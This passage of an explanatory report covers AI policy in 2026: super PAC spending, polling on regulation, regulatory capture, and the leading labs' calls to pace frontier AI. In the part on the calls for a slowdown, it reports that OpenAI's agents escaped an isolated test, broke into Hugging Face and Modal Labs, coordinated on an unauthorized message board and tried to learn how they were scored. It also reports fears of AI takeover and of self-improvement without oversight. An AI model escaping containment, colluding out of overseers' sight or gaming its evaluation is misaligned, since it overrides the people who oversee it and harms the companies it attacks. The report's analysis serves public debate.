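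Bores lost narrowly on June 23, 2026, to Micah Lasher, who took 39% of the vote. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, supported a moratorium on data centers. On election night, Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*.

The $8 million probably did not decide the race. Lasher was already the favorite and had $10 million of help from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the pro-regulation group Encode, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). If so, the attacks may have made him a serious candidate, but they cannot account for all of his later rise, which also followed $18 million of advertising in his favor.

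Even if the money did defeat Bores, the winner also supported AI safety rules. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that Leading the Future might have done better to support Bores. The group did not celebrate the result. It was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way, according to a person familiar with its strategy cited in Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*.

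Carson called the loss a "strategic victory" for the safety side because that side had shown it could raise money. Adam Kovacevich of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress replied, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." He has a point, since Public First spent more than its rival and still lost. It is harder to judge whether the campaign achieved its other purpose, deterring politicians from sponsoring AI bills, because nobody can count the bills they decided not to write.

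### What the advertisements said

An early advertisement against Bores warned that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). Later advertisements instead attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, whose software helps the government enforce immigration law. Lonsdale, a Leading the Future donor, co-founded Palantir.

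By August, the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, had collected more than 175 advertisements by AI super PACs. Its researchers told Jenkins that most of the ads did not discuss AI as an issue.

This is some evidence that campaign professionals did not expect the argument against regulation to win votes, but they may have thought that voters cared more about other things. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, found that AI ranked only 29th in importance among 39 issues, though it had risen faster than any other. Crypto super PACs had also said little about crypto in 2024. The Bores race is stronger evidence, because the group tried the argument there before switching to immigration, although Manhattan Democrats are not typical voters.

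In Kansas, one group, Alliance for a Better Future, did advertise AI itself and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit". The Republican senator the group supported lost, but it had spent only $81,000 on the race, so its message had little to do with the result.

### The November results

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate races over the election cycle, according to Tech Influence Watch, which is run by the researcher and industry critic Molly White. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) uses a different tally of $72.3 million for congressional races, with $44.4 million spent by groups favoring stronger rules and $27.9 million by groups favoring light regulation.

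Both main networks took part in several close general elections, although some of this spending came during the primaries:

| Race | Network's choice | Spent | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: Graham (R) | $4.8 million | Andrews (D) |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future: Flint (R) | $590,000 | Forstag (D) |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future: Buckhout (R) | $509,000 | Davis (D) |
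| Florida 25th | Leading the Future: Moskowitz (D) | $260,000 | Moskowitz (D) |
| Florida 25th | Public First: Singer (R) | $857,000 | Moskowitz (D) |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First: Marques (R) | $960,000 | Figures (D) |
| Colorado 8th | Public First: against Evans (R) | $600,000 | Rutinel (D) |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: Ricketts (R) | $274,000 | Ricketts (R) |

A candidate's party predicts these results much better than the source of the money does. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, and most Republicans backed by either network lost. The light-regulation side's candidate in Florida was a Democrat, which may be why he won. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a House seat in San Francisco with Public First's support, but the district was certain to elect a Democrat.

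Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, another pro-regulation group, tried to defeat 10 candidates in the general election, and all 10 lost. Nearly all were Republicans, however, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

Win rates can also overstate a super PAC's influence. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains how crypto super PACs produced similar records in 2024 and 2026 by giving small sums to candidates who were going to win anyway. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. It also failed to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate in 2026, although the industry spent $64 million on the race.

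Leading the Future followed a similar strategy in the autumn. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Observers told him the groups had realized how unpopular AI was. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline" over the industry's support.

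Supporting candidates who are likely to win anyway can still bring influence, because a grateful winner may listen to the donor when a bill comes up. This influence would not show in election results, so the better test will be how those winners vote on preemption and safety rules in the next Congress. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future says it is preparing for 2028.

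### What voters choose when asked

The elections are a poor measure of opinion on AI regulation. The exit poll on AI and data centers did not ask voters what they wanted done. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that more voters named other concerns, such as corruption and the cost of living. Voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, but someone can oppose a data center without wanting any rule on frontier models.

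In April and May 2025, Gallup asked more than 3,000 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. Respondents favored keeping the rules by 80% to 9%. Gallup's partner in the survey was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competition against China, not a group campaigning for safety rules.

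The Pew Research Center surveyed more than 5,000 adults in August 2024. It found that 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far.

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 poll of Republican voters on testing before release is weaker evidence, because approving of a test is easier than accepting slower progress in return for one. An NBC News poll in March 2026, which Rogelberg cites, found that 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, but that doesn't show how much delay they would accept either.

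Gallup's question mentions a sacrifice only in abstract terms. Some people might choose speed if told that rules would delay a cancer treatment by a year, and others might favor rules more strongly if the question mentioned biological weapons. The polls therefore show that the argument against slowing AI starts with weak public support, but they cannot show whether the argument is correct.

### Regulatory capture

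The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He wrote that, in general, "regulation is acquired by the industry". Dickinson (2026) quotes this line in *Law Proofing the Future*. Companies can use the state to keep out competitors. One of Stigler's examples was the federal board that controlled American airlines, which had not let a new major carrier start since 1938.

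Capture is possible because a few companies gain a lot while everyone else loses a little. If a rule is worth $1 billion a year to five companies and costs each American about $3, the companies will hire lobbyists and hardly anyone else will notice.

Stigler was mainly describing companies that want regulation. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss described what they called "corrosive" capture, in which companies get rules weakened or removed. Leading the Future's campaign raises concerns about corrosive capture. When Andreessen called his opponents "Bootleggers", he was accusing them of the kind Stigler described.

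Wei and colleagues looked for both in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They interviewed 17 experts on AI policy, who worried most that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favored some goals too heavily over others. The experts described several ways in which companies gain influence:

- **Agenda-setting**, which 15 of the 17 mentioned. Companies influence which problems officials discuss and which solutions seem realistic.
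- **Advocacy**, which 13 mentioned. This includes lobbying and other direct attempts to persuade officials.
- **Academic capture**, which 10 mentioned. Researchers may depend on companies for money, data or computing power.
- **Information management**, which 9 mentioned. Companies know more about their models than officials do and can choose what to share.

These are the judgments of a small group, so they suggest how influence might work but don't measure how much it changes laws. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia together spent $50.9 million lobbying Congress in 2025, almost twice what the super PACs favoring light regulation spent on congressional races in the whole election cycle.

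In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested one part of the concern about information, that companies overwhelm officials with technical material, using 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, whereas they should have supplied more if the concern were right. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources.

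The result weakens the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. But counting citations doesn't show which comments officials followed, and it leaves out private meetings and data that companies never release. Tran and colleagues discuss earlier research on other industries, which found that well-resourced businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules.

### Interested parties can be right

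A company's approval of a final rule does not prove capture either, because the company may have been right. Similarly, the financial interest of Leading the Future's donors is a good reason to check their claims about innovation and China, but it does not make those claims false. CCIA's $600 billion estimate would be just as flawed if a university had published it.

Anthropic's claims need checking too. Critics accuse it of using safety arguments to serve its business, but a law that helps Anthropic could still prevent a disaster.

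Dickinson argues that new rules for technology tend to entrench large companies, and that existing law on fraud and injury can usually handle new harms. He is right that fixed costs favor large companies. But the RAISE Act, the law that made Bores a target, exempts small companies, so it does little to protect the largest developers from smaller competitors. A license that only five companies could afford would protect those five from competition, even if safety groups wrote its rules.

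## The September 2026 calls for a coordinated slowdown

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were asking for limits on their own industry while OpenAI's president was helping to pay for a campaign against AI rules. The three leaders still expected AI to transform the world, but they now treated its power as a reason to develop it more slowly, provided their rivals slowed down too.

### From Anthropic's warning to the July letter

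On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The company disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

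That month, Dario Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that he and others worried about safety had mostly asked for transparency laws, export controls on chips and data on AI's effects on jobs, because little else seemed politically possible while AI looked like an ordinary consumer product. He now thought these measures were not enough. Congress can take several years to act, and he expected AI to become far more powerful within a year or two. He saw this speed as a reason to start regulating sooner, whereas opponents of regulation often cite it to argue that any rule will soon be obsolete.

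Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body for frontier AI that summer. Amodei and Altman had also described regulators they would accept, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared the three plans:

| Proposer | Existing model | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | The US aviation regulator (FAA) | A federal agency could block a model's release from the start |
| Hassabis | The body that polices US stockbrokers (FINRA) | Companies would fund it and the government would oversee it. Reviews before release would be voluntary at first and might become compulsory |
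| Altman | The UN's nuclear watchdog (IAEA) | A US-led forum would certify countries and companies, and reward them with access to models and markets |

Amodei's plan comes closest to licensing. Hassabis wanted industry money so that the body could hire good engineers and afford large tests. That would solve the shortage of money that the Commerce Department's testing office has now, but examiners paid by the companies they examine may go easy on them.

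On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into other companies' systems. A week later, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a joint letter (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The list of signatories on the *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) website later reached 1,171, though some news reports gave totals above 1,200. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with its wording.

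The signatories' only request was that the US government back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development, meaning AI research done by AI. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they wanted to be able to pause later. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

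The signatories did not list the tools, but outside experts told Nolan that companies would need a neutral way to check that everyone had slowed down. Without one, a company could agree to a limit and secretly keep training. Developing such a check does not delay any model, so the argument against delay has almost no force against the letter and applies only to a slowdown that might follow.

### Amodei's three steps

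Amodei (2026) called for a coordinated slowdown in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He began with AI's benefits, writing that it could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Andreessen could have used the same story to argue against any delay.

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down anyway. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of models. In November, METR, an independent evaluator, found evidence of this at Anthropic. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

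His other reason was the break-in by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, behaving just as badly, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gave no calculation to support this.

His plan had three steps, which governments and companies could take in any order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Banks already work with government supervisors in this way.
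2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some agreements would need government support, because competitors who jointly hold back their products may violate antitrust law.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including a way to verify that each side complies.

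Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI did the same. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026).

Amodei still thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense. The models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks in any significant way, so researchers would have learned little from studying them. He compared studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models show these behaviors, and he believed researchers could use an extra year or two to greatly reduce the danger. Nick Bostrom's paper on timing similarly favored pausing once an advanced system exists for researchers to study.

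Amodei did not estimate how much a slowdown would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Under the break-even formula for people now alive, a two-year delay to an AI that would avert half of all deaths has to cut that risk by about 0.76 percentage points.

### Altman's admission and the other supporters

Days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI published its own call for mandatory national safety requirements. Chris Lehane had told the White House in 2025 that losing fair use would effectively end the AI race. He now promised to advocate for international rules on when development should slow or stop, and accepted that models' capabilities might improve more slowly as a result.

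Altman acknowledged the drawbacks more directly, writing that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because "interventions like safety cases and monitoring have significant costs". A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. He judged that pacing would be "well worth this cost" and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". In an earlier podcast interview, he had said that society might need time to protect itself against each new level of ability.

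Altman therefore accepted the second premise of the argument against regulation, that precautions delay AI's benefits, but rejected its conclusion. He did not quantify the delay. But he runs a company that would lose revenue from it, so his statement is better evidence that precautions delay those benefits than similar complaints from people who oppose precautions.

Elon Musk shared Amodei's essay and wrote, "Dario is right." He had earlier suggested that rivals test each other's models for a week or two before release, since they have both the expertise and a motive to find faults. The same motive could lead them to exaggerate faults to hold a competitor back. Hassabis said the details needed work but the direction was correct. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of companies to control it.

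### The refusals

Mark Zuckerberg rejected coordination, although his chief scientist had signed the July letter. He wrote that every developer has both "the responsibility and incentive" to train only as fast as it safely can, and that companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said, "The market forces are already there". He thought companies should pace themselves until they are confident that customers will appreciate the product, and that no new laws were needed. Nvidia sells chips to most frontier developers, so a slowdown could reduce its sales.

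Constantin reported that David Sacks, who had called the fears a panic, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, without asking for anything in return. House Speaker Mike Johnson took a similar view in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said, but a moratorium would mean that "we will lose our edge to China".

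Johnson's objection is strong against a slowdown by American companies alone. If they halved their pace for a year and Chinese developers did not, a six-month lead would disappear. The objection is much weaker against Amodei's third step, because a slowdown that included China would leave the lead roughly as it was. The difficulty with that step is verification, which the July letter sought help with.

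President Trump called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also claimed that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. His administration had used export-control law to cut off foreign access to Fable 5 in June, but that law does not require a developer to contain its models during a test. Some Republicans disagreed, including Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to begin by regulating itself.

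### Testing the claim that incentives are enough

The Hugging Face incident is a good test of what Zuckerberg and Huang said, because OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to avoid it. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The models found a previously unknown software flaw that let them reach the internet, then used stolen credentials and other flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems. According to Axios, they also broke into the cloud company Modal Labs.

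METR found in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring them. News reports had said they were trying to steal the test's answers.

According to Nolan, Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. Liability can't make a company stop an attack it doesn't know about, though it can give the company a reason to monitor its tests better beforehand. In this case that reason was not strong enough. Investors and customers can punish carelessness only when they hear about it, and Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, complain that OpenAI was slow to disclose the incident and that its first account understated its seriousness.

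OpenAI then paused training and locked away the research model, although no law required either, which gives Zuckerberg's view some support. In November, California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, so liability may still have some effect. But the attack did little economic harm, and courts usually base damages on the actual harm, which may be much smaller than the harm a company risked.

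Product liability, which Sacks prefers, would not have covered much of the incident. Constantin notes that strict European rules start on December 9, 2026. Under them, an injured person need not prove that a software maker was careless. But the rules compensate only individuals, and Hugging Face is a company. They also apply only to products on the market, and the research model was not on the market.

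Liability can be too weak even when a company knows the danger. Suppose a precaution costs a developer $1 billion, mostly because customers leave for rivals while its model is late, and lowers the chance of a $300 billion accident by one percentage point. On average the precaution prevents $3 billion of damage, so society should want it. But if the developer would go bankrupt after paying $50 billion, the precaution saves the company only $500 million on average, so the company will not take it.

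If every rival has to take the same precaution, fewer customers leave, and the cost might fall to $200 million, which is worth paying even for a company that considers only its own losses. A developer may therefore sincerely support a common rule that it would not follow alone. This is the best reply to Johnson and Sacks, who told worried companies to slow down by themselves.

### The charge that safety talk serves the companies

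People who want more regulation of AI also criticized the calls. Some think warnings about catastrophe help large developers, because officials who believe the warnings may trust only a few well-connected companies with powerful AI. Axios pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and government contacts to handle a complicated certification process, while startups do not.

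Others think that safety work helps companies avoid binding rules. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), by Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge, argues that protective technology can weaken oversight in two ways. A company can use a technique such as synthetic data, which imitates real records, to argue that privacy law no longer applies to what it does. Or it can publish its own safety tests and encourage officials to adopt them, so that the industry writes its own standards. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that investigates automated decisions, likewise argued in April 2026 that the industry's talk of safety serves the companies.

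A related complaint is that speculative dangers take attention from ordinary ones. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, imagines a government that ignores drones hitting passenger jets and instead pays people to study superintelligent dogs flying drones. Greenwood notes that aviation experts wrote the usual slow and boring rules for drones. This is a fair warning about who should write rules for AI, but AI agents have already broken into companies, so that danger is no longer speculative.

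Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, gave the fullest reply to the charge of bad faith. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won computing's highest award for work that led to modern AI, give similar warnings. Others, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, risked large sums when they left AI companies to speak out. Alexander also showed that Amodei discussed the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed, and already hoped in 2017 to make companies cooperate.

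This is strong evidence that the fear is sincere. It doesn't answer Yew and Judge, because a sincere company can still propose standards that favor it, or run voluntary tests that officials treat as a substitute for law. Johnson treated such tests that way when he said companies could police themselves, and Sacks had argued in May that a federal review was unnecessary because companies were already cooperating. But Amodei asked governments to require embedded evaluators at his rivals as well as his own company. If Congress did so, his voluntary step would have led to a binding rule instead of preventing one.

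In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected to a strategy that Alexander defends, in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can and use their lead to make it safer. Buterin thinks this amounts to the same race that openly nationalistic entrepreneurs want, presented more politely. Developers can answer that stopping alone would leave AI development to less careful rivals. But that argument would justify almost any speed, which is a good reason to let outsiders check what the companies do with their lead.

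### Whether a pause could become permanent

People who take both the benefits and the dangers of AI seriously can still disagree widely, as two November 2026 posts on the forum LessWrong show. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) called it an "obvious pragmatic fact" that the stakes of over-regulating AI are tiny compared with those of under-regulating it. She added that a badly designed rule will usually just slow AI more than anyone intended, which is also a small harm by comparison. She likened someone who fears an extremely long pause to a person on fire who refuses to let others put out the flames in case he can never get warm again. She thought such a pause was unlikely, because people would not forget about something so valuable.

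In the other post, *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) feared that outcome. The author argued that AI progress depends on rising investment in the short run and on Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, in the long run. Because investment depends on momentum, investors frightened away by a pause might not return, and only the slow improvement of chips would remain. The author considered never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction, because without it everyone alive would eventually die anyway.

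Grace and wolajacy differ mainly about how likely a pause is to become permanent, which can determine whether a pause is worthwhile. Suppose a pause would lower the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%. Even if losing AI forever were as bad as a catastrophe, the pause would be worthwhile as long as the chance of never restarting was below about 11%. The pause easily meets that condition if the chance is as low as Grace thinks, but not if it is as high as wolajacy thinks.

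There is some historical evidence for both. Funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and recovered both times. But American utilities ordered almost no new nuclear reactors for decades after the 1970s, although the technology worked. Moore's law also weakens wolajacy's argument. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same training run costs a tenth as much after about seven years, so restarting would get easier even without a boom.

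Neither author was writing mainly about Amodei's and Altman's proposals. Under those proposals, companies would keep training and selling models, so investors would have less reason to leave. The fear of a permanent halt applies much more to a ban than to a slowdown.

### The proposed ban and what has been agreed

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

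Reason magazine objected in November that the bill would outlaw existing AI systems. Legislators could narrow the list of traits, but that would not entirely solve the problem, because a ban that waits until superintelligence exists may come too late, while a ban on earlier systems will prohibit some that are useful and harmless. The bill would also require giving up much more than a 30-day review or a safety plan would, so the cost-of-delay and race arguments are strongest against it. Casar later said that his priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, the danger Amodei put first. In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a national emergency and again urged a pause and a ban.

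Congress has not passed the ban or any of the milder bills. One milder bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control, according to Roll Call. Another, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require a "kill switch" in powerful models. Senator Mark Warner, a former technology executive, told reporters that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

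On November 30 Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with principles for legislation. He argued that the size of AI's risks depends on how people build and govern it. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that Amodei warned against trusting large technology companies to regulate themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, lists the principles in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. He complained that Amodei still opens his essays by asserting AI's great potential instead of arguing for it.

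In November, AI companies signed French President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI safety and security. A safety group said the call lacked teeth, according to a headline in the notes to Ctrl-Alt-Speech's *When The Chips Are Down*. The OpenAI incident prompted Australia to announce plans for a regulator and compulsory reporting of AI breaches. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, but as of early December 2026 no law or international agreement limits how fast any company may develop frontier AI.
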